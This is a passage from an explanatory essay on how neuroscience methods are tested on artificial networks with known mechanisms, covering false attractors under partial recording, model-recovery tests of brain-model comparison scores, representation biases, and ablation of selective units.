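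*Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024), however, suggests that some tasks strongly constrain the mechanism. It examined a diverse set of networks trained to remember a position on a circle. The networks differed in detail, but all of them stored the position on a continuous set of slow points.

Part of that agreement might come from the training method. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalized new networks for resembling ones that had already learned the task. This produced networks that solved the task without the usual fixed-point attractors or sets of slow points, so ordinary training had evidently been finding only some of the available solutions.

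The penalties used in training also affect which solution a network learns. In a model of a simple memory task, *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) shows that penalizing large weights leads to a solution in which the recurrent connections support a single pattern. Penalizing high activity instead leads to a solution that passes the memory through many patterns and briefly amplifies it.

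Penalising large weights favours an attractor. One unit with a connection of weight 1 to itself can hold a number indefinitely. A chain of ten units, each passing the number to the next, needs nine connections of weight 1 to hold it for ten steps. If training penalises the sum of the squared weights, the chain's penalty is nine times the single unit's. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained all their networks with some penalty on large weights, so the networks' similar fixed points may partly reflect that penalty.

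Sussillo and Barak hypothesized that fixed points reveal how a network computes, but they reveal very little about the chain. Its only fixed point is zero activity, where all its eigenvalues are zero. These eigenvalues, read one at a time, imply that any memory is gone after a single step, yet the chain holds a memory for ten steps. The rule of 1/(1 − λ) steps describes a pattern that fades on its own, whereas in a chain each pattern turns into the next.

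### A chain mistaken for an attractor

Many neuroscientists now train a network to reproduce recordings from an animal, rather than to perform a task, and then analyse the network as a stand-in for the brain. Researchers using this approach have proposed that line attractors in the brain accumulate internal drives and rewards. For example, one study proposed an approximate line attractor for aggression in the hypothalamus.

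In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) tested the approach on two simulated circuits that add up an input over time: a line attractor and a feedforward chain with some extra connections to its last stage. They recorded 5 per cent of the cells in each and fitted a standard linear model with five hidden signals.

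Both models reproduced the recordings very well, and both contained a line attractor. For the chain this was false.

Qian and colleagues used a score from the aggression study to measure how much a circuit looks like a line attractor. In continuous time, a pattern with eigenvalue λ fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − λ), where τ is the time constant of a single cell. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two longest time constants. For example, eigenvalues of 0.99 and 0.9 give time constants of 100τ and 10τ, and a score of log₂(100/10), or about 3.3. The aggression study took any score above 1 as a sign of an approximate line attractor. The models of both circuits scored above 6, so their slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next. In the real chain, all the eigenvalues are zero, so all the time constants are equal and the score should be 0.

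A simplified case shows where the false attractor comes from. Suppose every cell in a chain receives its own random noise and passes its activity on with a weight of 1. The experimenter records only the last cell. That cell's own noise contributes a variance of 1, in suitable units. Noise from the cell before it adds 1/2, noise from the next cell back adds 3/8, the next adds 5/16, and so on.

The experimenter's model contains only the recorded cell, so it can explain the extra variance only by letting the cell excite itself. A cell with a self-connection of weight *a* has a variance of 1/(1 − a). Matching this to the recorded variance gives:

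| Cells in the chain | Variance of the last cell | Inferred self-connection | Inferred time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | τ |
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.72 | 3.5τ |
| 100 | 11.3 | 0.91 | 11.3τ |
| 1,000 | 35.7 | 0.97 | 35.7τ |

The true self-connection is zero in every row, but the last cell looks more like an attractor as the experimenter leaves more cells unrecorded. Qian and colleagues prove more generally that, for a fixed number of recorded cells, the largest inferred eigenvalue approaches 1 as the chain grows, while the others approach zero.

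These values assume unlimited data. The problem also occurs in circuits that are not chains. In circuits whose connections were built from just two or three patterns, and whose eigenvalues were again all zero, models fitted to 5 per cent of the cells contained a false line or plane of slow points. Qian and colleagues also tested four fitting methods on nonlinear circuits, and all four produced false attractor structure, including rhythms that the real circuit could not sustain. The errors persisted when Qian and colleagues gave the model extra units to represent the unrecorded cells.

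Most of the errors are false positives, in which the method finds a line attractor that the real circuit lacks. When the real circuit was a good line attractor with symmetric connections, the method found it even with 5 per cent of the cells. A fitted model without an attractor would therefore be fairly good evidence against a line attractor of this kind, but finding one does not rule out a chain.

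Researchers often choose the smallest number of hidden signals that explains most of the variance. For these two circuits, that rule would select at most two signals, which is too few to represent a long chain.

As with errors in inferred wiring, a direct disturbance could settle the question. An experimenter could briefly excite the last cell of a 79-cell chain, for which the method infers a self-connection of about 0.9. If the self-connection were real, 74 per cent of the extra activity would remain after 3τ. In the actual chain, only 5 per cent would remain. But if the stimulation also excited cells further up the chain, their activity would keep arriving at the last cell and the difference would shrink. Qian and colleagues do not say how precisely an experimenter would have to target the last cell.

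### Good fits with false mechanisms

Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025) aimed to make such tests routine with the *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, which the 2026 version calls the *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*. It supplies simulated recordings from networks trained on tasks, so researchers can compare a method's results with the true dynamics. Many earlier tests used standard mathematical systems such as the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of moving air. Those systems are hard to reconstruct, but they don't perform a task and usually receive little or no outside input.

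Versteeg and colleagues grade a fitted model on three criteria:

- Reconstruction is how well the model reproduces activity that it did not see during fitting.
- Simplicity is whether the model avoids inventing features that the real system lacks.
- Input accuracy is whether the model infers the right outside inputs, when nobody has recorded them.

A model can do well on reconstruction and badly on simplicity. Suppose the real system has one hidden signal and the model has two equally strong ones, a perfect copy of the real signal and an invented signal unrelated to it. If the model's output ignores the invented signal, the reconstruction is perfect. The researcher can detect the invented signal by trying to predict the model's signals from the real one. The real signal explains 100 per cent of the copy's variance and none of the invented signal's, or 50 per cent on average. Versteeg and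 colleagues warn that models with invented features often reconstruct activity better than models without them, so the model with the best fit can be a worse explanation.

The single tanh unit from earlier shows why inputs need a separate check. With its self-connection and no input, it rests at 0.96 and retains a memory of a past pulse. A unit with no self-connection and a steady input of 1.92 has the same resting activity but retains no memory. A model that has to infer the inputs as well as the dynamics may therefore attribute the activity to a steady input when a self-connection sustains it.

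Researchers cannot calculate simplicity or input accuracy for a brain, because both require knowing the true system. They can instead train several models independently and trust mainly the features that the models share. This would not have exposed the false attractor in the chain, because all the models would probably have contained it.

*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) tested models on the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic description of how a nerve cell produces a spike. The models received only the cell's input current and voltage and had to infer the rest. The study concludes that recovering the cell's hidden states does not prove that a model has recovered the mechanism that drives them.

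Partial knowledge of the wiring can help a model recover the circuit. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a simulated zebrafish in which one group of cells depends on structured input from another. A model given no wiring information largely failed to recover this input and instead reproduced the activity through false feedback within the receiving group, much as the models of the chain did. A second model, given a list of the connections between the two groups but not their strengths, recovered the pattern of strengths, including which connections were excitatory and which inhibitory. When the researchers pushed both models into an extreme state and let them relax, the model with the list closely followed the original circuit, while the other produced oscillations that the original circuit did not have.

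## Known networks put in the brain's place to test model comparison

Many vision researchers use a network that engineers have already trained to recognise objects in photographs. They show the same pictures to the network and to an animal, then test how well the network's activity predicts the activity of cells in the animal's brain. Public leaderboards such as Brain-Score rank networks by how accurate these predictions are, and researchers often take the best predictor to be the network that works most like the brain.

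Some researchers have used model comparison to draw conclusions about the brain's wiring. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) cite one such study in *System Identification of Neural Systems*. Its researchers argued for recurrent connections in the visual system, partly because recurrent networks better predicted the responses of its cells. In another comparison, the best predictor of cells that respond to faces was a computer-graphics model whose operations have no obvious counterpart in neurons and synapses.

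The leaderboard scores are also very close. Han and colleagues compared 15 networks of quite different designs with recordings from monkeys. In three of four visual areas, the standard deviation of the scores was below 0.03. Either the networks are about equally good models of those areas, or the scoring method can't distinguish them.

Model recovery can help decide between these explanations:

1. Choose one network from a list of candidates to play the brain.
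2. Record its activity, or have it generate responses.
3. Score every candidate against these data with the method under test.
4. Check whether the true network comes first, then repeat with another network playing the brain.

The recovery rate is the share of tests in which the true network wins. With 20 candidates, guessing would give 5 per cent.

### Regression and centred kernel alignment

Let *X* be a table of the candidate's activity, with one row per picture and one column per unit, and let *Y* be the same table for the target, which is either a brain or the network playing it. Linear regression predicts each target unit as a weighted sum of the candidate's units. It chooses the weights *β* that minimise

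‖Y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and λ sets a penalty on large weights. In the cross-validated version, the researcher fits the weights on some of the pictures and predicts the responses to the others. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses. Han and colleagues used the median over the target's units and gave each candidate credit for its best layer.

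Centred kernel alignment (CKA) has no weights to fit. After subtracting each unit's average from its activity, the researcher computes

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

This amounts to making a table for each network of how similar its responses to the two pictures in each pair are, then measuring how well the two networks' tables agree. A score of 1 means the tables are the same apart from overall scale.

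Regression and CKA can disagree about how similar two networks are. Suppose two networks each have one unit that distinguishes animals from tools and another that distinguishes large objects from small ones. Both units vary equally strongly in the first network, but in the second, the animal unit varies three times as strongly as the size unit. Regression can predict each network perfectly from the other because its weights can rescale each unit. With equal numbers of large and small animals and tools, CKA is only 0.78, because the second network's responses differ much more between an animal and a tool than between a large object and a small one.

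### Six candidates, with the true design among them

Han and colleagues used six candidates. Three were convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), which apply the same small filters all over a picture. The other three were a recurrent network (CORnet-S), a transformer and an MLP-Mixer. The transformer uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from different parts of a picture, while the MLP-Mixer combines it through fixed weights.

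Each target had the same architecture and training data as one candidate but started training from different random weights, except for the Mixer, whose target and candidate were identical. Han and colleagues sampled 3,000 units from each target layer and added no noise. These conditions are favorable, since Han and colleagues estimate that matching the coverage of real single-cell recordings would mean sampling between 1 and 200 units per layer.

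With regression, the correct architecture scored highest for most target layers, but a different architecture scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. Some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, matched the recurrent CORnet-S best. A neuroscientist with that result would have wrongly concluded that the target was recurrent, the kind of conclusion researchers have drawn about the brain.

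CKA ranked the correct architecture first for the targets tested, although some wrong candidates scored nearly as high. The gap widened when Han and colleagues included all of the target's units.

Photographs and computer-generated objects separated the candidates better than textures and noise, even for early layers, although neuroscientists often use textures and noise to study the corresponding brain areas. Part of this difference may come from the number of pictures, since there were only 135 texture and noise images and at least 3,000 of each of the other kinds.

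AlexNet predicted the monkey recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, or slightly better. A modest score at predicting brain recordings is therefore weak evidence that the brain works differently from AlexNet.

### Convolution or attention

Nobody expects the brain's exact design to be on a list of candidates. A more realistic question is whether the scores can identify a broad feature of the design, such as convolution or attention. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets, and left each target's own architecture out of the candidates. In many target layers, the two classes did not differ significantly in their average scores:

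| Target | Unclear layers, regression | Unclear layers, CKA |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 3 | 1 |
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 6 | 7 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 1 | 7 |

Even a significant difference between the two classes' average scores may not help someone who compares only a few networks. With 12 networks in one class and 14 in the other, a gap of 1.2 standard deviations would pass the significance test that Han and colleagues used. If the scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen network from the wrong class would still score higher than one from the right class about one time in five.

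Some of the overlap may be real similarity, because three of the 14 transformers were Swin networks, which borrow features from convolutional ones. For that reason, Wu, Saha and colleagues treat Swin networks as a separate family in *Measuring the Measures* (2025).

### Twenty networks and millions of human judgements

Han and colleagues' targets were free of noise, unlike people and brains. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, added realistic noise to a test based on human behaviour. They used a public dataset in which people saw photographs of three objects at a time, drawn from a set of 1,854, and picked the odd one out.

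A network can do this task if the researcher calculates how similar its responses to each pair of pictures are. The probability of picking a picture depends on the similarity *S* of the other two:

P(car is odd) = exp(S(dog, cat)/T) / the sum of the same term for all three pairs

If *T* is 1 and the similarities are 2 for dog and cat, 1 for dog and car, and 0 for cat and car, the network picks the car 67 per cent of the time, the cat 24 per cent and the dog 9 per cent. Raising *T* makes the choices more random.

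Before calculating the similarities, researchers usually fit each network to the human data by allowing any linear mixture of its units. Avitan and Golan fitted 20 networks this way to 4.5 million human judgements. They then set *T* for each network so that its choices were as variable as people's. A person's answer matches the majority answer of other people 67.8 per cent of the time.

Each adjusted network in turn generated artificial judgements. All 20 original networks, including the one behind the data, then had to learn a new adjustment from these judgements and predict choices about pictures they had not been fitted to. Avitan and Golan ran 600 such contests for each amount of data:

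| Simulated training trials | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| a few thousand | below 20% |
| 100,000 | below 50% |
| 4.2 million | below 80% |

Recovery levelled off, near 70 per cent with 30 candidates, so more trials of the same kind would probably not fix the problem. Avitan and Golan also tried counting a win as correct if the winner had the same type of training as the true network, or the same type of architecture. The rate was still only about 74 per cent for training and 70 per cent for architecture. When the wrong network won, it therefore usually had the wrong type of training and architecture too.

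### How a network loses on its own data

One network, a version of CLIP that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions, often ranked first even when another network had generated the data. Four of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second on data they had generated themselves.

Avitan and Golan traced much of this to the adjustment, which fitted all the networks to the same human judgements and so made their patterns of similarity between pictures much more alike. Before the adjustment, these patterns were quite different, with correlations between networks mostly from 0.2 to 0.5. Networks that had changed a lot were harder to recover. This is probably because the true network starts each comparison in its original form and has to relearn a large change from noisy choices, while a competing network that began closer to the human pattern has less to learn.

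Recovery did not improve when Avitan and Golan reduced every network to 500 signals, which gave all the networks the same number of weights to fit. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that recovery is imperfect because networks with more units have more weights.

Restricting the adjustment made the true network easier to identify but the human judgements harder to predict. Averaging Avitan and Golan's results for the 20 networks gives these accuracies on the human data, where guessing would score 33 per cent:

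| Adjustment allowed | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst network |
|---|---|---|
| none | 43.2% | 16.8 points |
| one weight per unit | 49.4% | 15.9 points |
| any mixture into 30 signals | 55.7% | 8.2 points |
| any linear mixture | 55.5% | 8.9 points |

The more flexible adjustments raised accuracy by about 12 points and roughly halved the gap between the best and worst networks. The fully flexible mixture was no more accurate than the one limited to 30 signals, so at least some of the flexibility that researchers routinely allow does not improve accuracy.

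The case for allowing no adjustment is weaker than the recovery tests suggest. In those tests, an unadjusted network generated the data, so one unadjusted candidate was exactly right. No existing network is likely to match people exactly without adjustment, so scoring without it could lead researchers to reject a network that has the right features but weights them differently than people do.

Avitan and Golan note that the problem could be larger or smaller for brain recordings, which contain many continuous signals instead of single choices. They also regard recovering the true model from a closed list as a minimum requirement, because in a real study the true model isn't on the list.

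### Recording only a few neurons

Another problem is that brain recordings capture only a small sample of an area's neurons. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) show in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* that this systematically lowers CKA. With few neurons, the main patterns in the recorded responses mix with one another and no longer line up with those of the whole population.

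The effect can be large. Suppose the responses of a whole area contain *D* independent patterns of equal strength, and the experimenter records *N* neurons at random. Even a perfect model of the area would then get a CKA of only about

1 / √(1 + (D + 1)/N)

With 100 patterns, that is 0.41 for 20 neurons, 0.71 for 100 neurons and 0.95 for 1,000. An experimenter who recorded 20 neurons in one area and 1,000 in another might conclude that the model fits the second area much better, even if it fits both perfectly.

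The ranking of candidates is more reliable. If they are all compared with the same recorded neurons, the shortfall on average multiplies their CKA scores by the same factor. But a small sample also adds random error, which can reverse the order of two candidates with similar scores.

Kang and colleagues propose a correction that estimates the similarity for the whole population. The correction assumes that the strengths of the patterns follow a power law, and it can reliably recover only the strongest patterns.

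### Moving a test from brains to language models

Researchers have also begun to apply brain tests to large language models, the networks behind chatbots. In *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, a September preprint, van Rooyen (2026) proposes that anyone doing this should first measure and report how often the test gives a wrong answer in the new setting.

The example tests whether information becomes available for report and use all at once or gradually. In the human version, people hear a faint sound many times. Brain responses that fall into two groups instead of varying smoothly support a theory that access is all-or-none. In the language model version, clues in a text replace the sound, and different concepts replace the participants.

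The human test assumes that every item has the same threshold, which can be false for concepts. Suppose the model's response rises smoothly around two clues for half the concepts and around six clues for the other half. At four clues, responses are high for the first half and low for the second, so the test indicates two states even though every response rises smoothly.

Van Rooyen simulated 12,000 datasets without two states. The statistical models from the human test, used unchanged, wrongly found two states in 989 of them. That is an error rate of 8 per cent overall, but 651 of the errors came from the 1,000 datasets in which the thresholds varied most. A revised test made no such errors and found two states in 599 of 600 datasets that did have them, though all 600 were easy cases. Its uncertainty intervals were still too narrow in half of the 12 smooth settings, and van Rooyen does not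 yet consider it ready for a confirmatory study.

These simulations can't show that two states in a language model would mean what they mean in a person.

### Choosing pictures on which the networks disagree

Defenders of model comparison can reply that using ordinary pictures makes it needlessly hard to tell models apart. If two networks predict the same responses to nearly every photograph, a researcher needs to test them on photographs where their predictions differ.

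*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared six networks that shared an architecture but had learned different tasks. The researchers asked 864 people to judge how different the two faces in each pair looked. On randomly chosen synthetic faces seen from the front, no network predicted the judgements significantly better than any other. The researchers then used a computer to design pairs for which the networks' predictions differed, and on these pairs two of the six networks predicted the judgements clearly worse than the rest.

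Better pictures produced clearer winners, but the winner sometimes changed with the kind of picture. A network trained to identify people in photographs beat all five others on random photorealistic faces but lost to four of them on random synthetic faces in varied poses. A study with only one kind of face could therefore have led to a confident conclusion that did not hold for another kind.

Unfamiliar stimuli can also expose a model that fits well for the wrong reasons. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, an automated search on a simulated zebrafish found models that had the best accuracy on ordinary test data but failed on a new kind of stimulus. Han and colleagues suggest designing stimuli to target a particular difference in architecture. For example, distant parts of a picture can interact directly in a densely connected network but not in one with only local connections.

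### Stricter comparisons

Another remedy is to give the score less freedom. Wu and colleagues measured how well four scores separate families of networks, using 35 vision networks. Their measure, d′, is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between them, divided by the typical spread:

| Score | Freedom allowed | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| representational similarity analysis (RSA) | none; compares tables of differences between pictures | 3.95 |
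| soft matching | pairing up individual units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | rotating or reflecting the whole pattern | 3.03 |
| linear regression | any weighted sum | 2.02 |

Separating families is useful only if the families differ in the way the researcher cares about. Among the recurrent networks trained on laboratory tasks, for instance, a similarity score separated networks that solved the task in much the same way. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed their families differed in the relevant way. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) suggests that regression may separate families poorly because the information it measures is similar across them.

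A stricter score is not always better at identifying a network's family. In Han and colleagues' test of convolution against attention, regression gave unclear results for 10 layers, while the stricter CKA, a close relative of RSA, did so for 15.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) defends regression on theoretical grounds. It argues that if two networks have found minimal solutions to a sufficiently hard task, and one can be predicted linearly from the other, then they match much more closely than linear prediction alone requires, down to the individual axes of their activity. Even then, they may not be similar by RSA or CKA. To apply this argument to a brain area, a researcher would have to show that the area has a minimal solution to such a task.

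### Comparing brains with other brains

A model's score is easier to judge next to the score that another brain would get. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) say researchers should report both scores, using the strictest comparison that suits the question. On some standard monkey recordings, networks already reach about 90 per cent of the score that one monkey gets as a model of another. A new network that gains another point on those recordings may not be a better model, and Feather and colleagues recommend moving to new benchmarks.

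Two models can also reach the same overall score by predicting different parts of the brain's response. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) therefore breaks the response into separate dimensions and checks whether a model predicts the same dimensions that other people's brains predict. A model that scores well by predicting other dimensions would fail.

Han and colleagues' results with complete coverage suggest that recording more neurons would also help, but the researchers doubt that similarity scores alone will ever settle questions of architecture. They recommend testing a model's architecture separately, with standard experiments on the brain's anatomy. If the model that predicts best depends on a particular kind of connection, anatomists can check whether the brain area has it.

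## Networks trained to compute known features

Similarity scores and many other analyses give most weight to the signals that account for most of a system's activity. This makes sense only if those signals also matter most to what the system does. Researchers can test that assumption by training a network to compute several features of its input, each with its own output. They then know what the network computes, which is the top level of Marr's scheme, even if they don't know the steps. If the assumption is right, features with equal roles in the output should be about equally prominent in the network's activity.

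Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) ran this test on several kinds of network in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They found that some features accounted for far more of the activity than others with the same role. They call this imbalance a representation bias. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) later reviewed the results for neuroscientists in *Representation biases*.

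### An easy feature and a hard one

The simplest network received a list of ones and zeros and had two outputs. One had to copy a particular digit, and the other had to indicate whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The remaining digits were irrelevant. The odd-or-even feature is much harder to learn because changing any one of the four digits changes the answer. If the digits are random, knowing three of them reveals nothing about whether the sum is odd.

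After training, the network got both answers right on every new input. Each output was a weighted sum of the activities of the 64 units in the last hidden layer, so from that layer onwards the two features had equivalent jobs. Lampinen and colleagues then tried to predict the 64 activities from the value of each feature:

share of variance = 1 − (variance left after the prediction) / (total variance)

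The easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 per cent. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature tended to respond more strongly to the easy one. An experimenter who recorded one of these units would probably have labelled it a detector for the easy feature.

### Why the easy feature took up more of the activity

One cause is the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and that feature's share of the activity kept growing long afterwards, as the network learned the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still had the larger share.

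The rest of the gap exists because there are many ways to compute a hard feature. A network may respond to particular combinations of the four digits without responding much to the final odd-or-even answer. To include this activity, the researchers measured how much variance all 16 combinations explained. The gap vanished in networks that had learned the hard feature first. This analysis accounts for the bias in one small network, but it requires knowing in advance which inputs matter, and neuroscientists rarely know that.

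Features present in 10 per cent of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. Part of this difference comes from how variance is calculated. If two features change the activity by the same amount, the variance each explains is proportional to the share of examples with the feature times the share without it. The rarer feature therefore explains 36 per cent as much variance (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, compared with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25).

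The bias sometimes favoured a feature other than the easy one. Transformers that reported several features in sequence generally represented the earlier ones more strongly. Convolutional networks trained to name the colour, texture and shape of an object favoured colour, which is the easiest to learn. ResNets, which add shortcuts between layers, favoured shape on the same task, but favoured colour and texture when the researchers added two irrelevant objects to the picture. Researchers therefore have no general rule for correcting the bias in an unfamiliar system.

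### A worked example

Suppose a network has two units whose activity is (3*a*, *b*). The features *a* and *b* are each +1 or −1, independently and equally often. The next layer multiplies the activity of the *a* unit by 1/3 and that of the *b* unit by 1, so the output is *a* + *b*. The two features contribute equally to the output but look very different in the activity:

| Measure | Feature *a* | Feature *b* |
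|---|---|---|
| Change in the output when the feature changes sign | 2 | 2 |
| Distance the activity moves | 6 | 2 |
| Share of the activity's variance | 90% | 10% |
| CKA with a network that computes only this feature | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activity varies most, and researchers often keep only the top few. Here the top component is *a*. Keeping only *a* preserves 90 per cent of the activity's variance, which many researchers would consider plenty, but only half of the output's variance.

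Lampinen and colleagues saw the same effect in one of their trained networks. When they kept only the top two components, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature, but its accuracy on the hard feature was no better than chance unless they kept at least four. In other networks, each additional easy feature moved the hard feature down one component, from the third with one easy feature to the sixth with four. A brain area or language model may represent hundreds of features, so a plot of its top two or three components could easily leave out most of them.

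Similarity analysis has the same problem. The example network is nearly identical to a network that computes only *a* under CKA, one of the scores researchers use to rank models of the brain. Lampinen and colleagues compared the trained networks using representational similarity analysis, which is closely related to CKA. A network that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one and very different from those that computed only the hard one.

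Regression can avoid the problem in the example if the researcher scores each unit separately. A model that contains only *a* then predicts one unit perfectly and the other not at all, which exposes the missing feature. This works only because each unit carries a single feature. The trained networks were more like a case where the two units carry 3*a* + *b* and 3*a* − *b*. The same model then predicts both units with a correlation of 0.95, so the separate scores don't reveal that *b* is missing.

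Some interpretability tools, such as sparse autoencoders, have a similar weakness. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a network's activity from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Its training penalises the squared error, so in the example the penalty for leaving out *a* would be nine times the penalty for leaving out *b*.

### Two ways to compute the same thing

Two networks can compute the same feature from the same inputs and still have quite different activity. Suppose two networks report whether exactly one of two digits, X and Y, is 1. One has a unit for "at least one is 1" and a unit for "both are 1", and subtracts the second from the first. The other has a unit for "only X is 1" and a unit for "only Y is 1", and adds them.

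| X, Y | At least one, both | Only X, only Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The subtracting network responds identically to 1, 0 and 0, 1, and the adding network responds identically to 0, 0 and 1, 1. Since each network loses a distinction that the other keeps, no formula can fully convert one's activity into the other's. If all four inputs are equally common, regression from either network explains only a third of the variance in the other, even though both are noiseless.

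This complicates judging a model of the brain by how well one brain predicts another. Researchers often call that score a noise ceiling and treat anything above it as noise. For these two networks, the ceiling would be a third, and everything above it would be part of the computation. A model that reached the ceiling could therefore still lack much of what either network does. In one comparison, networks trained on several easy features matched networks trained on several hard features better than the hard-feature networks matched each other, even though the easy-feature networks could not do the hard tasks.

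### Computing on encrypted data

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, to show how much a system's activity can differ from the computation it performs. A toy version for addition encrypts each number by adding a random secret digit and keeping only the last digit of the result. With the secret digits 4 and 9, the numbers 3 and 5 become 7 and 4. These add up to 11, which becomes 1 when only the last digit is kept. The secret digits add up to 13, which becomes 3 in the same way. Subtracting 3 from 1 gives −2, and adding 10 to make the result a positive digit gives 8, the correct sum of 3 and 5.

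If the secret digits are new each time, the encrypted digits are equally likely to have any value, whatever the original numbers are. Someone who recorded only the encrypted digits would find flat tuning curves and no correlation with the numbers, even though the machine adds correctly every time. Fully homomorphic encryption schemes can compute any combination of additions and multiplications.

The homomorphic encryption example refutes the claim that a system must represent what it computes in a readable form, but it provides very little evidence about how often brains or trained networks fail to do so. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar practical limits may push brains and networks towards simpler formats. Ordinary training also does not reward a network for making its representations unreadable. A system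 must also decrypt its results before it can act on them, so at least the signals near the muscles or the output must be readable. In the trained network, the last hidden layer had to contain both answers in a form that a weighted sum could extract. The hard feature was only weakly represented there, but anyone who knew to look for it could find it.

### Sharply tuned units

Researchers who study single units often make a related assumption, that a unit which responds strongly to one kind of input must be important for processing it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on networks that classify images. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class:

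selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

Here *m* is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and *r* is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 6 for aeroplanes and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. They then ablated units one at a time by holding each unit's activity at zero.

In a network that read handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much damage ablating it did (the correlation was only 0.095). In a network that classified small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating selective units tended to do less harm, though nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. Lindsay lists single-cell selectivity among the tools that studies of artificial networks have already cast doubt on, and attributes its popularity partly to the years when neuroscientists could record only one cell at a time.

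Nobody knew the true importance of these units, so ablation served as the standard, although it is known to miss some effects. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), a direct reply, objects to averaging over all classes. It found that removing a unit selective for beds barely changed a network's overall accuracy but greatly damaged its recognition of bed-related classes. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, losing one entirely lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The objection is weaker for the digits and the small photographs, which have only ten classes each.

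Backups can also hide a part's role, as with the smoke alarm's two detectors. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided both problems by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised class selectivity, changing how much of it a network learned. Penalising it raised one network's accuracy by over 2 per cent. In another, cutting average selectivity to about a twentieth of its original level lowered accuracy by only about 2 per cent. Rewarding it made every network less accurate. So these networks did not need class-selective units, though a network that develops them without a penalty may still use them.

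Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that class selectivity rose sharply in the first few passes through the training data and then fell in all but the last part of the network. Suppressing it from the start impaired learning, while suppressing it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. Class-selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network may therefore be mostly left over from early training. In the last part, which determines the predicted class, ablating class-selective units did more harm than ablating random units.

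Results from language models look more favourable to selectivity, at least for groups of units. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found that ablating language-selective neurons in six models disrupted other language tasks by 20.4 per cent and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5 per cent. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), ablating the 0.5 per cent of units most selective for grammar lowered performance on a grammar test by 5.34 per cent, against 0.97 per cent for random units. Ablating the most selective 5 per cent lowered it by 15.17 per cent, against 12.72 per cent for random units, so most of the advantage came from the most selective units.

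These findings don't contradict Morcos and colleagues, who tested selectivity for classes and said their results might not extend to other features. In large models, the effects of removing single neurons may be too small to rank. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) found that the median effect of removing one neuron was about a quarter of the smallest effect the test could measure. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends removing a feature's whole direction, meaning the combination of units that carries it, because training spreads each feature over many units.

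### Causal tests

Changing the activity along a feature's direction also addresses part of the concern about variance. Lampinen and colleagues found each direction by subtracting the network's average activity when the feature was absent from its average activity when the feature was present. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference. A large enough change along the easy feature's direction flipped the easy answer for every input without changing the hard one. Changes along the hard feature's direction did the reverse, unless they were extreme. The test therefore showed that both features were causes of the output, which their shares of variance did not show.

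However, experimenters have to choose which directions to push, and they usually choose ones they have already found with principal components, regression or clustering. In the worked example, someone who kept only the top component would confirm that *a* affects the output and might never test *b*. A strong push can also hide a second cause. If an experimenter forces one of the smoke alarm's detectors on, the bell rings whether or not the other detector is on.

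Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking whether the known features explain all of it. This works well in their network because anyone who lists the two outputs will notice that the easy feature explains only one of them. An animal's behaviour is much harder to list, so a neuroscientist may not realise that some of it is unexplained.

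### When variance does matter

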